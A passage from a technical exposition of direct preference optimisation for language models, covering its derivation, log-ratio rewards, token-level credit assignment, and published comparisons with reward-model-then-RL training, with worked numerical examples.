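$$Z(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

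The quantity to minimise is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first reaches its minimum of zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy.

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly for a language model, because $Z(x)$ sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. Reward-then-RL therefore approaches $\pi^*$ by trial and error. DPO instead uses the formula in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

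$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, point out that this holds for any reward, so it also holds for the unknown reward behind people's judgements. The remaining obstacle is $Z(x)$. But a judge compares two responses to the same prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. The term $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears in both and cancels:

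$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\Big).$$

The last step is to fit this probability to the data by maximum likelihood, with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$. Write $\hat r(x,y)$ for the log-ratio reward of this policy, $\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. If $y_w$ is the response the judge preferred and $y_l$ the one the judge rejected, the loss is

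$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

The DPO loss is the usual loss for a reward model, with the log-ratio reward as the score. Each comparison requires only four log-probabilities, two from the policy being trained and two from the reference policy. The reference policy's two can be computed in advance. The prompt's normalising constant cancels in these comparisons, and it also cancels when people rank several responses to one prompt.

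### Two responses with known rewards

In the two-step example, let the complete L and R runs be two responses to the same prompt. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, $Z=0.5e+0.5=1.859$ and $\log Z=0.620$.

| Response | True reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Log-ratio reward | Log-ratio reward plus log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L run | 1 | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.380 | 1 |
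| R run | 0 | 0.5 | 0.269 | −0.620 | 0 |

The log ratios differ by 1, which is the true gap between the rewards. DPO can find this gap without being given the payoffs. If a judge prefers the L run in 73.1% of comparisons, the loss is lowest when the log ratios differ by 1, and the policy then takes L with probability 0.731.

If the reference policy takes L only 20% of the time, the log ratios become 0.705 for L and −0.295 for R. They still differ by 1, but the trained policy takes L with probability 0.405, so it chooses R, the worse response, more often. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the loss depends on how far the policy has improved on the reference policy's odds. The log-ratio reward correctly ranks L first, whereas ranking responses by the policy's raw probabilities would put R first.

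### What the gradient does

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\Big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big)\Big].$$

A training step goes against the gradient, so it pushes up the log-probability of the preferred response and pushes down that of the rejected one. As with an explicit reward model, the factor multiplying the gradient is the probability, under the current scores, that the rejected response would be preferred. It is 0.5 at the start, when the trained and reference policies are identical, and falls as the log-ratio reward comes to favour the preferred response.

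This weight determines where the policy stops changing. At the optimum in the two-step example, 73.1% of comparisons push towards L with weight 0.269, and 26.9% push towards R with weight 0.731, so the pushes balance. If every comparison had the same weight, the pushes towards L would always be stronger, and the policy would move towards taking L every time. Rafailov and colleagues tried a method of this kind, called unlikelihood training, on summaries of Reddit posts. It produced meaningless text, including one summary that kept repeating the word "when".

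The pushes do not guarantee that the preferred response becomes more likely. The loss contains only the difference between the two log ratios, so, as Lambert notes, it can fall while both responses lose probability, provided the rejected one loses more. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, explain why this is common. Averaged over the reference policy's responses, the log-ratio reward is

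$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

which is negative whenever the policies differ. In the two-step example with a uniform reference, the average is −0.120. Developers often make the reference policy by fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses. If the reference policy has learned their distribution, the average log ratio of the preferred responses must therefore fall below zero. In the 2024 experiments, the log ratios of both preferred and rejected summaries fell after such fine-tuning, though the gap between them grew. Without it, those of the preferred summaries stayed above zero. A negative log-ratio reward therefore doesn't mean that people dislike a response.

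### One log-ratio reward per class

Rafailov and colleagues (2023) put two rewards in the same class if they differ by a term that depends only on the prompt, so that $r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+f(x)$. Rewards in the same class give the same preference probabilities and the same optimal policy under the KL-penalised objective. They prove that every class contains exactly one log-ratio reward if $\beta$ is positive and the reference policy gives every response a non-zero probability.

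Subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$ from any reward in the class gives the log-ratio reward in that class. To see that the class contains only one, suppose two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ have log-ratio rewards that differ by $f(x)$. Then $\pi'(y\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)\exp(f(x)/\beta)$. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1 over all responses, so $\exp(f(x)/\beta)=1$ and $f(x)=0$.

The theorem shows that using log ratios as rewards does not restrict which preferences DPO can represent, as long as the network can represent the corresponding policy. For a given set of preferences, the log-ratio reward is unique only when β and the reference policy are fixed. In the two-step example with a uniform reference and $\beta=1$, payoffs of 1 and 0 and payoffs of 6 and 5 both give log-ratio rewards of 0.380 and −0.620. Changing the reference policy's probability of L to 20% changes these rewards to 0.705 and −0.295,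 although the judge's preferences are the same.

The theorem therefore supplies a convention for choosing one reward from each class, much as an economist's anchor does, and adds no information about people. The convention is

$$\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)=1.$$

Direct preference optimisation sets the level of the log-ratio rewards separately for each prompt. Two responses worth 1 and 0 on one prompt can therefore get the same log-ratio rewards as two responses worth 11 and 10 on another. Comparing log-ratio rewards across prompts doesn't show which response people value more.

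### The first experiments

The original tests compared DPO with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm most often used in reward-then-RL. In the first test, GPT-2-large, a small language model, continued the openings of film reviews. The reward was known: a sentiment classifier's score for how positive each continuation was. The classifier also labelled the preference pairs used for training, six for each of 25,000 openings. At every level of KL divergence from the reference policy, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO received the classifier's true scores. Since the two methods have the same objective, this result reflects how well each optimised it.

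The other tests had no known reward, so the researchers asked GPT-4 to choose between each model's responses and a set of reference responses. For summaries of Reddit posts, both methods started from the same fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters. The sampling temperature in the table controls randomness, and at 0 the model always picks its most probable next token.

| Test | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
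| Reddit posts, win rate against human-written summaries, temperature 0 | about 61% | 57% |
| News articles, same models without further training, temperature 0 | 36% | 26% |
| News articles, temperature 0.25 | 31% | 23% |

The gap between DPO and PPO in summarising Reddit posts is smaller than the effect of rewording the question put to the judge, GPT-4. In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 47% of the time when asked which was better, and 54% of the time when also told to value concision. People preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues used the second wording for their main results because it matched people's choices better. GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other.

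The dialogue test used 170,000 conversations with an AI assistant. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred responses in the data, and it did about as well as generating 128 responses and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. The test provides little evidence about PPO, because the researchers took a PPO model from another source and found no prompt or temperature that made it do better than an untuned model, Pythia-2.8B.

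These results made DPO a credible alternative on models of up to 6 billion parameters. According to Lambert, researchers took until about autumn 2023 to find data and settings that worked well, after which models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 made DPO popular. Open models including Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 still used it in 2025. Lambert thinks DPO can produce a solid model but not the best one, and that the choice of algorithm matters far less than the base model and the data.

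### The log ratio of a single token

DPO's derivation treats a whole response as one action, but a language model chooses one token at a time. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log ratio is the sum of the tokens' log ratios. In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues worked out what each term in this sum represents.

In their account, each token is an action $a$ that takes the text so far, $s$, to a longer text, $s'$. There is no discounting, and the value is zero once the response has ended. The soft-optimal policy with a KL penalty satisfies

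$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\beta},\qquad \pi(a\mid s)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

Taking the logarithm of the last equation and substituting the first gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s).$$

The log-ratio reward of a token is thus the true reward after potential shaping, with the soft value $V$ as the potential. It is also the token's soft advantage. Summing these rewards over a response cancels the intermediate values and leaves the true return minus $V(s_0)$. Since $V(s_0)$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)$, the token-level derivation gives the same loss as before.

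The paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function*, comes from writing these equations slightly differently. If $Q$ includes $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the policy is an ordinary softmax of $Q/\beta$. The language model's logits, the raw scores it computes for each token, then serve as Q-values.

With a uniform reference and $\beta=1$, the steps of the two-step example have these log-ratio rewards.

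| Step | True reward | Value before | Value after | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take L | 0 | 0.620 | 1 | 0.380 |
| Finish in $s_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Take R | 0 | 0.620 | 0 | −0.620 |
| Finish in $s_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the credit goes to the first choice rather than to the step where the agent receives the reward, because the reward is already certain once the agent reaches $s_1$.

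The token-level theorem is that every class of rewards related by potential shaping contains a log-ratio reward. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as DPO's ability to learn any dense reward function, meaning any reward given token by token. That is true only up to shaping, which is a large exception for text because each piece of text can arise in only one way, by adding its tokens in order. Any two ways of dividing a response's total score among its tokens therefore differ by potential shaping. The log ratio's convention, which now applies in every state, selects one division by requiring exp(reward/β) to average 1 under the reference policy.

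The paper also proves that the one-to-one match between rewards and soft Q-functions holds for text generation without discounting. The proof works backwards from the last token and relies on a growing text never returning to an earlier state. An observer still can't recover the reward from behaviour, because adding a constant to all the logits in a state leaves the policy unchanged.

An agent trained on the log-ratio rewards in the table would still favour L if the successors of L and R were swapped, a familiar problem for anyone who wants the original per-step reward. This matters less when a model writes a single response, because adding a token to a text always has the same effect. It matters more when a model uses software tools or holds a conversation, because the next state then depends on something outside the model.

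The cancellation also depends on deterministic transitions. If chance affects the next state, the log ratio contains the average value of the possible next states instead of the value of the one that occurred. The difference between these values remains in the sum, so the total log ratio no longer equals the return minus a constant.

### Assigning credit and searching

Shaping makes the log ratio useful for finding the parts of a response that matter. If the judge's reward comes only at the end, a token's log ratio measures how much that token improved or damaged the response's prospects of a high reward. The log ratio should therefore be low where a mistake occurs.

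Rafailov and colleagues looked for this pattern in a model with 2.8 billion parameters that they had trained on comparisons of whole summaries. In one example, a Reddit user had been offered $38,000 for an entry-level job, and the researchers changed the summary to describe a $250,000 offer for a management position. The log ratios changed mainly at the two false statements. The evidence consists of a few hand-picked examples, and the researchers called for larger tests.

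Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, trained a small model with DPO and used its log ratios as token scores to select 30% of the tokens in a data set. Training other models on those tokens alone worked better than competing methods, even for models up to 16.8 times as large as the small model. *ARCA* (2026) describes another method, Reinforced Token Optimization, which uses DPO log ratios as the reward for each token in PPO.

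Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, extended the idea beyond DPO. For an unfinished response, they proved that the log ratios so far add up to

$$\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\exp(\hat r(y)/\beta)\;\big|\;\text{text so far}\big],$$

where $\hat r(y)$ is the log-ratio reward of the complete response and the average is over the ways the reference policy might finish it. This is a soft average of the final reward. As β grows it approaches the ordinary average, and as β shrinks it approaches the maximum. If the reference policy finishes a maths solution correctly half the time, and the final rewards are 1 and 0, the soft average is 0.51 with $\beta=10$, 0.62 with $\beta=1$ and 0.97 with $\beta=0.05$.

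The formula holds for any two language models, whatever loss they were trained with, so it isn't evidence that the scores are accurate. In tests on maths problems, however, Yuan and colleagues chose among candidate solutions more accurately with these running totals than with a method that estimated labels for each step, and they used less than 1/38 of the training data.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. They argue that training constrains only the total reward for each response, so many ways of dividing it among the tokens fit equally well. The convention that fixes the log ratio in every state does not remove this ambiguity in practice, because it gives a unique answer only once the whole policy is known, and real data sets contain just a few of the possible responses to each prompt. For example, if the only data for a prompt are comparisons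 of two responses that differ in two places, a policy can fit the judge's preference by changing its probabilities at either place or both.

Gao's team tested how well log ratios locate mistakes in written reasoning. On the ProcessBench benchmark, a small model trained with DPO scored 27.8 out of 100, and one trained with Yuan's approach scored 25.4. Training the running total directly at every point in the solution raised the score to 39.1, which suggests that the log-ratio formula is sound but that labels for whole responses train its parts poorly. *Se-DPO* (2026) reports that the tokens with the largest log ratios at earlier stages of training overlap only partly with those at the end.

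The shaping identity implies that $\beta$ times the policy's log-probability of a response equals the true return plus $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, minus a constant that is the same for all responses to one prompt. The most probable response is therefore the one with the highest sum of true return and $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial responses at once, is a standard way to look for it.

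Rafailov and colleagues raised the win rate of their summaries by 10–15% by using five beams instead of one. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and worse, as expected when a search exploits errors in a learned reward. Even a perfect search for the most probable response may miss the one with the highest reward. When the reference policy takes L 20% of the time, for example, R is the most probable response but does not have the highest reward. A search for the highest reward would have to use log ratios instead of probabilities.

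### What the reading needs

To recover a reward from a trained policy, an observer needs the right β, the right reference policy and a policy that is optimal for that reward. In the two-step example, the true gap between L and R is 1, and the table shows the gap an observer would infer if one of these requirements were not met.

| Situation | Inferred gap |
|---|---|
| Everything correct | 1 |
| β was 1, but the observer assumes 0.1 | 0.1 |
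| The reference policy took L 20% of the time, but the observer assumes 50% | −0.386 |
| Training from a uniform reference stopped when the policy took L 60% of the time | 0.405 |

A wrong β is the mildest of these errors. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes β as the coefficient that converts log ratios into units of reward, so a wrong value multiplies every reward gap by the same factor and doesn't change the ranking. The correct value varies between models. The original DPO experiments mostly used 0.1, but used 0.5 for summaries. A reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better response by about 22,000 when $\beta=0.1$, and by 7.4 when $\beta=0.5$.

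A wrong reference policy can reverse the ranking, as in the third row, because the observer attributes the true reference policy's tendencies to the reward. This mistake is easy to make with a language model trained in several stages. Comparing the final model with the original pretrained one gives a log ratio that mixes the effects of all the stages.

The third condition always holds in one sense, because any policy with non-zero probabilities is optimal for its own log-ratio reward, just as any policy is soft-optimal for its own log-probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always optimal for some reward, but add that this reward may not be smooth or well behaved. The formula therefore gives a reward for every model, including one that never learned from preferences. That reward matches the judges' reward, up to a constant for each prompt, only if training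 reached the optimum for the judges' reward. In the last row of the table, the policy is optimal for a gap of 0.405, and the judges' gap of 1 cannot be inferred from its probabilities.

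## When the log-ratio method and reward-then-RL give different policies, 2023–2026

DPO and reward-then-RL start from the same objective, but reward-then-RL usually produces the better policy. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) investigate why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They cite academic, industrial and open-source studies that found this pattern, and note that developers of the most capable models almost always train a reward model and then use it to score responses that the policy generates during training. They call this online training, as opposed to offline training on a fixed set of preference comparisons. Its advantage is puzzling because a reward model fitted to comparisons can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and new responses add none if the reward model labels them.

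### When the two methods must agree

Swamy's team first proved that, under ideal conditions, training a separate reward model makes no difference. Suppose the explicit reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy's log ratios. Both methods then fit the same set of rewards to the same comparisons with the same loss, so they find the same best reward $\hat r$. DPO stops there, with the policy $\hat\pi$ whose log-ratio reward is $\hat r$. Reward-then-RL still has to find the best policy for $\hat r$, which is the reference policy reweighted by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$. But

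$$\hat r=\beta\log\frac{\hat\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(\hat r/\beta)=\hat\pi,$$

so it ends at the same policy.

In the two-step example with a uniform reference policy and β = 1, if judges prefer the L run in seven comparisons out of ten, the reward model learns a gap of $\log(7/3)=0.847$ instead of the true 1. Reinforcement learning then gives a policy that takes L 70% of the time. DPO also gives 70%, so both methods reproduce the same sampling error.

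The proof holds for any number of comparisons, even if they don't cover every response. It assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that the policy class contains the policy given by the formula. When several policies fit the data equally well, the two methods have the same set of solutions but may arrive at different ones.

Swamy and colleagues prove a similar result for demonstrations. SPIN treats human-written responses as preferred and the policy's own responses as rejected. A simple version makes the same average update as supervised fine-tuning, because the policy's probabilities must sum to one and so pushing down its own responses has no effect on average.

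### When the policy cannot express the reward

The derivation of DPO assumes that the policy can be any probability distribution over responses. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can express only some distributions and only some log-ratio rewards. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, worked out what happens if the true reward is not among them. With unlimited comparisons, DPO finds the expressible reward $r$ that minimises

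$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^*(y\succ y'\mid x)\,\|\,P_r(y\succ y'\mid x)\big).$$

Here $P^*$ is the true preference probability, $P_r$ is the probability under reward $r$, and $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of comparisons between $y$ and $y'$ in the data. DPO therefore projects the true reward onto the nearest expressible one, using a distance that gives more weight to pairs that are compared more often. If the true reward is expressible, the distance is zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, the counts can affect which policy DPO produces.

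Gopalan and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one parameter, θ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $(e^\theta, e^{-\theta}, 1)$. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it chooses each response a third of the time and earns an average reward of 2. Raising θ makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely.

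The log-ratio reward of response 1 is βθ higher than that of response 3, and the log-ratio reward of response 2 is βθ lower. No θ can therefore place both response 1 and response 2 above response 3, as the true rewards do. If nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO sets βθ = 1 to match their true reward gap of 1, which gives θ = 0.1 when β = 10. The policy then favours response 1 over response 2, even though response 2 is the best. The table shows how the result depends on which pairs people compare.

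| Comparisons in the data | θ | Probabilities of responses 1, 2 and 3 | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost all 1 against 3 | 0.1 | 36.7%, 30.1%, 33.2% | 1.97 |
| Almost all 1 against 2 | −0.05 | 31.7%, 35.0%, 33.3% | 2.02 |
| Almost all 2 against 3 | −0.2 | 26.9%, 40.2%, 32.9% | 2.07 |
| Each pair equally often | −0.043 | 31.9%, 34.8%, 33.3% | 2.01 |
| None: optimise the true reward with the KL penalty | about −0.05 | 31.7%, 35.0%, 33.3% | 2.02 |

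When most comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, training makes the policy worse than the reference policy. Comparing mostly responses 2 and 3 gives the highest average reward, but the policy moves so far from the reference policy that its score after subtracting the KL penalty is 1.94, below the 2 it would get by staying there.

This failure occurs even with unlimited comparisons and an exact optimum. Reward-then-RL avoids it if its reward model can express the rewards 2, 3 and 1. The second stage then optimises over the policies that θ allows. The best policy's average reward can't be lower than the reference policy's, because keeping the reference policy is always an option and incurs no penalty. The equivalence theorem implies that a reward model restricted to the policy's own log ratios would make the same mistake as DPO.

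Shi and colleagues had described another failure with a limited policy class in 2025, in which DPO leaves the reference policy unchanged. Gopalan and colleagues point out that this case relies on a symmetrical reward, while their own case shows that DPO can make the policy worse.

The example also shows that log ratios can mislead an observer about the reward even when the policy is the best in its class. At θ = −0.05, the best available policy has log-ratio rewards of −0.5 for response 1 and 0.5 for response 2, relative to response 3. These rewards rank response 3 above response 1, although response 1 is better.

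### Adding the missing rewards

Gopalan's team based AuxDPO, a modified version of DPO, on a property of policies that stay close to the reference policy. When β is large, the best θ depends on the reward only through the average, over the reference policy's responses, of the reward times the gradient of the response's log-probability. In the example, those gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so only the reward gap between responses 1 and 2 matters, yet comparisons involving response 3 can still skew DPO's result.

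AuxDPO adds an adjustable number δ to each response's log-ratio reward during training. The δ values must not change the best policy, so here responses 1 and 2 must have the same δ. Setting δ to 1.5 for both and 0 for response 3 turns the log-ratio rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0 into 1, 2 and 0, and the differences between these match every true reward gap. As long as the data include all the pairs, the number of comparisons per pair no longer affects the result, and training settles near θ = −0.05.

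For a language model, AuxDPO needs two δ values per comparison and enforces the requirement only approximately, through a penalty on each batch of data. Without that penalty, the δ values could fit all the preferences on their own, and the policy would learn nothing.

The tests used three models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and measured how much training increased the share of pairs in which the correct or preferred response was more probable. AuxDPO increased this share more than DPO did in all 12 comparisons across two benchmarks, though another variant, IPO, beat AuxDPO in one. The difference was largest when the training data came from a different source than the test questions. After training on general preference data, Llama 3.1 8B answered 39.3% of MMLU-Pro knowledge test questions correctly with AuxDPO and 27.1% with DPO, compared with 25.4% before training. When the training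 questions came from the same test, it scored 52.0% with AuxDPO and 46.6% with DPO.

AuxDPO's lead was also clear when the researchers trained only a small part of the model, as their explanation predicts. But they didn't compare it with a policy trained by reward-then-RL, so the tests show that AuxDPO improves on DPO but not whether it closes the gap with reward-then-RL.

### Near-certain preferences

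Azar and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that if every judge prefers one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model can fit the data perfectly only with an infinite reward gap. DPO's loss keeps falling as the log ratios move apart, so training pushes the rejected response's probability towards zero. The KL penalty is supposed to prevent this, but β changes only how quickly it happens. Most preference data sets contain each pair only once, so the judges look unanimous on every pair.

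In the two-step example, suppose the reference policy takes L 20% of the time and the only comparison favours L. Optimising the DPO loss exactly makes the policy take L every time. Reward-then-RL has the same solution in theory, because an unrestricted reward model would also learn an infinite gap. In practice, developers can stop or restrain the reward model before the gap becomes extreme, so the penalty acts on a finite reward. With a reward gap of 3 and β = 1, the final policy takes L 83% of the time. Stopping DPO early also limits the damage, but the stopping time, rather than β, then controls how far the policy moves from the reference.

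Azar's team proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces DPO's loss with a squared one. Hu and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

IPO's loss is lowest at a finite gap, so β keeps its effect even when the judges are unanimous. For the single comparison above, IPO gives L a probability of 29% at β = 1 and 97% at β = 0.1.

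This protection changes what the log ratio measures. Under IPO, a response's log-ratio reward is its average probability of beating a response from the reference policy. If judges prefer the L run 73.1% of the time, the two runs' rewards differ by 0.231 on this measure, while the true reward gap is 1. An observer who treated an IPO policy as a DPO policy would rank the runs correctly but badly underestimate the gap.

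### Responses that nobody compared

Comparisons can also leave parts of the policy unconstrained, as they did for Contrastive Preference Learning. Suppose the reference policy gives each of three responses a probability of one third, and judges compare only the first two and like them equally. DPO's loss is the same if the policy instead gives the third response 80% and the other two 10% each.

Online reinforcement learning measures the KL penalty on the policy's own responses, so the penalty reflects the change. Raising the third response's probability to 80% adds a penalty of 0.46β, and training will raise it that far only if the reward model scores the response highly. The reward model may give it a high score by mistake, but the penalty still limits how far the error can shift the policy.

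Song and colleagues proved a theorem about this difference in 2024. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) summarises the result as showing that DPO and IPO are guaranteed to find the best policy only if the data cover the responses of every policy in the class, while online methods need coverage only for the best policy. Xu and colleagues supported this explanation with further theory and experiments, also in 2024. Song's team also proposed a compromise that keeps DPO's loss on the fixed comparisons and adds a KL penalty measured on newly generated responses.

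These results are consistent with the equivalence theorem. A policy that puts 80% probability on the third response is one of DPO's solutions, and a reward model that scores that response too highly is one of the solutions for reward-then-RL. The methods differ in which solution their training tends to reach. DPO can fail even with good coverage, as it does in Gopalan's example, where the reference policy gives each response a probability of one third.

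Razin and colleagues studied a related effect in 2024, in which the probability of preferred responses falls. Lambert illustrates it with the training of a one-billion-parameter Olmo model. The lost probability must shift to other responses, and Gopalan's one-parameter policy shows how it can shift to one that nobody judged. Suppose people compare only responses 1 and 3, and always prefer 3. DPO lowers θ because this makes response 1 less likely relative to response 3, but lowering θ also makes response 2 more likely.

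| θ | Response 1 (rejected) | Response 2 (never judged) | Response 3 (preferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| −1 | 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% |
| −3 | 0.2% | 95.0% | 4.7% |

If the judges are unanimous, the loss does not stop this process, and the probability of the preferred response falls almost to zero. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Fisch and colleagues (2024), who found that such outcomes are common when DPO overfits. The comparisons contain no information about response 2, so whether it is harmless or dangerous depends on what the policy's parameters happen to link together.

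### Criticisms that apply to both methods

Yang's team argues that DPO is equivalent to reward-then-RL only under a condition that earlier work had overlooked. The best policy for the KL-penalised objective must give each preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. For a pair whose true rewards differ by $\Delta r$, this requires

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}>-\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

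The condition fails when the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response. In the two-step example with β = 1 and a reference policy that takes L 20% of the time, the left side is −1.386 and the right side is −1, so the best policy still takes R more often than L.

But DPO gives the same policy as reward-then-RL in that case. If judges prefer the L run 73.1% of the time, both methods take L with probability 0.405. Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that DPO's substitution is valid whether or not their condition holds. To argue that the methods differ, they assume that DPO pushes the log ratios apart without limit, which happens when the labels for a pair are unanimous. A reward model fitted to the same labels would also diverge. They are therefore comparing DPO trained on unanimous labels with reinforcement learning on the true reward, which does not contradict the equivalence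 theorem.

Measuring the condition still shows how often the shared objective leaves the worse response more probable. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and β = 0.1, the condition failed for 45.5% of preference pairs. The reward term averaged only 0.20, while the reference policy's log-probability differences had a standard deviation of 46.69.

Yang's team proposes adding a margin to DPO's loss, so that training demands a wider gap between the two responses. This raised the length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 25.1% to 26.6%. The benefit was much larger when the researchers deliberately degraded the reference policy by training it on rejected responses. DPO then scored 15–17%, while the version with a margin scored 24–28%. These tests show that a bad reference policy hurts DPO's results, but they don't include a policy trained by reward-then-RL, whose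 results might have been hurt equally. The margin also inflates the log-ratio gap, so anyone inferring a reward from that gap has to subtract the margin first.

Hu and colleagues prove that DPO, IPO and similar losses can't improve a policy on prompts where it is weak without making it worse on prompts where it is already ideal. The proof holds for any definition of an ideal policy that keeps some randomness, such as one that chooses responses in proportion to people's preferences. Under that definition, if judges prefer the L run 73.1% of the time and the reference policy already takes L 73.1% of the time, the policy is ideal, but DPO with β = 1 raises the figure to 88.1%. Reward-then-RL also gives 88.1%, because it adds the same reward to the same starting point. The criticism is fair if the goal is to match the variety of human preferences, but a new optimisation method for the same objective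 wouldn't fix the problem.

### A controlled comparison

Published comparisons between DPO and reward-then-RL often change several things at once, such as the optimiser and the data, but Swamy's team tried to change only one. They trained Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using about 93,000 human comparisons. The policy and the reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and learned from the same comparisons. The reward model had one extra layer to output a score.

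For online training, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post. The reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries became a new preference pair. The researchers then trained the policy on these pairs with DPO, so the optimiser and its settings were the same as in offline training. GPT-4o judged the final summaries.

With the same number of training steps, online training won by about 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed roughly the same when the researchers used smaller fractions of the data. Online training also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without any new human judgements. The advantage remained when the researchers measured the training objective instead of using GPT-4o as the judge, so the choice of judge doesn't fully explain it.

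They considered six explanations.

| Proposed explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The policy's own responses are more informative | The reward model supplies their labels, so they contain no new information about people |
| DPO does not keep the policy close enough to the reference policy | Both versions used the same form of regularisation, and the gap remained |
| Online training is an easier optimisation problem | Both versions used the same optimiser, and nearly tripling the online data barely helped |
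| Reward models make better use of varied data | Online training still improved a DPO policy when one model had written all the summaries |
| Reward models are better at judging unfamiliar responses | They are, but they are also better at judging familiar ones |
| The reward is simpler to learn than the policy | This fits all the results above and predicts where the advantage should disappear |

The evidence against the first four explanations is uneven. The information argument shows that the policy's own responses aren't needed in principle, but they might still help a program with limited computing time. On the summaries written by one model, online training that started from the fine-tuned checkpoint only matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues accept that several of these factors may contribute, and claim only that none of them explains the whole gap.

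One test of the fifth explanation compared three ways of scoring a summary: the explicit reward model, the log-probability of a policy trained without a reference policy, and DPO's log ratio. On held-out comparisons of the same kind as the training data, the explicit model was the most accurate and the log ratio the least. The order was the same when each method had to choose the best of many new summaries. The methods that judged familiar kinds of responses better thus also judged new ones better, which leaves open why the explicit model learns more from the same data.

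### Why a reward might be easier to learn

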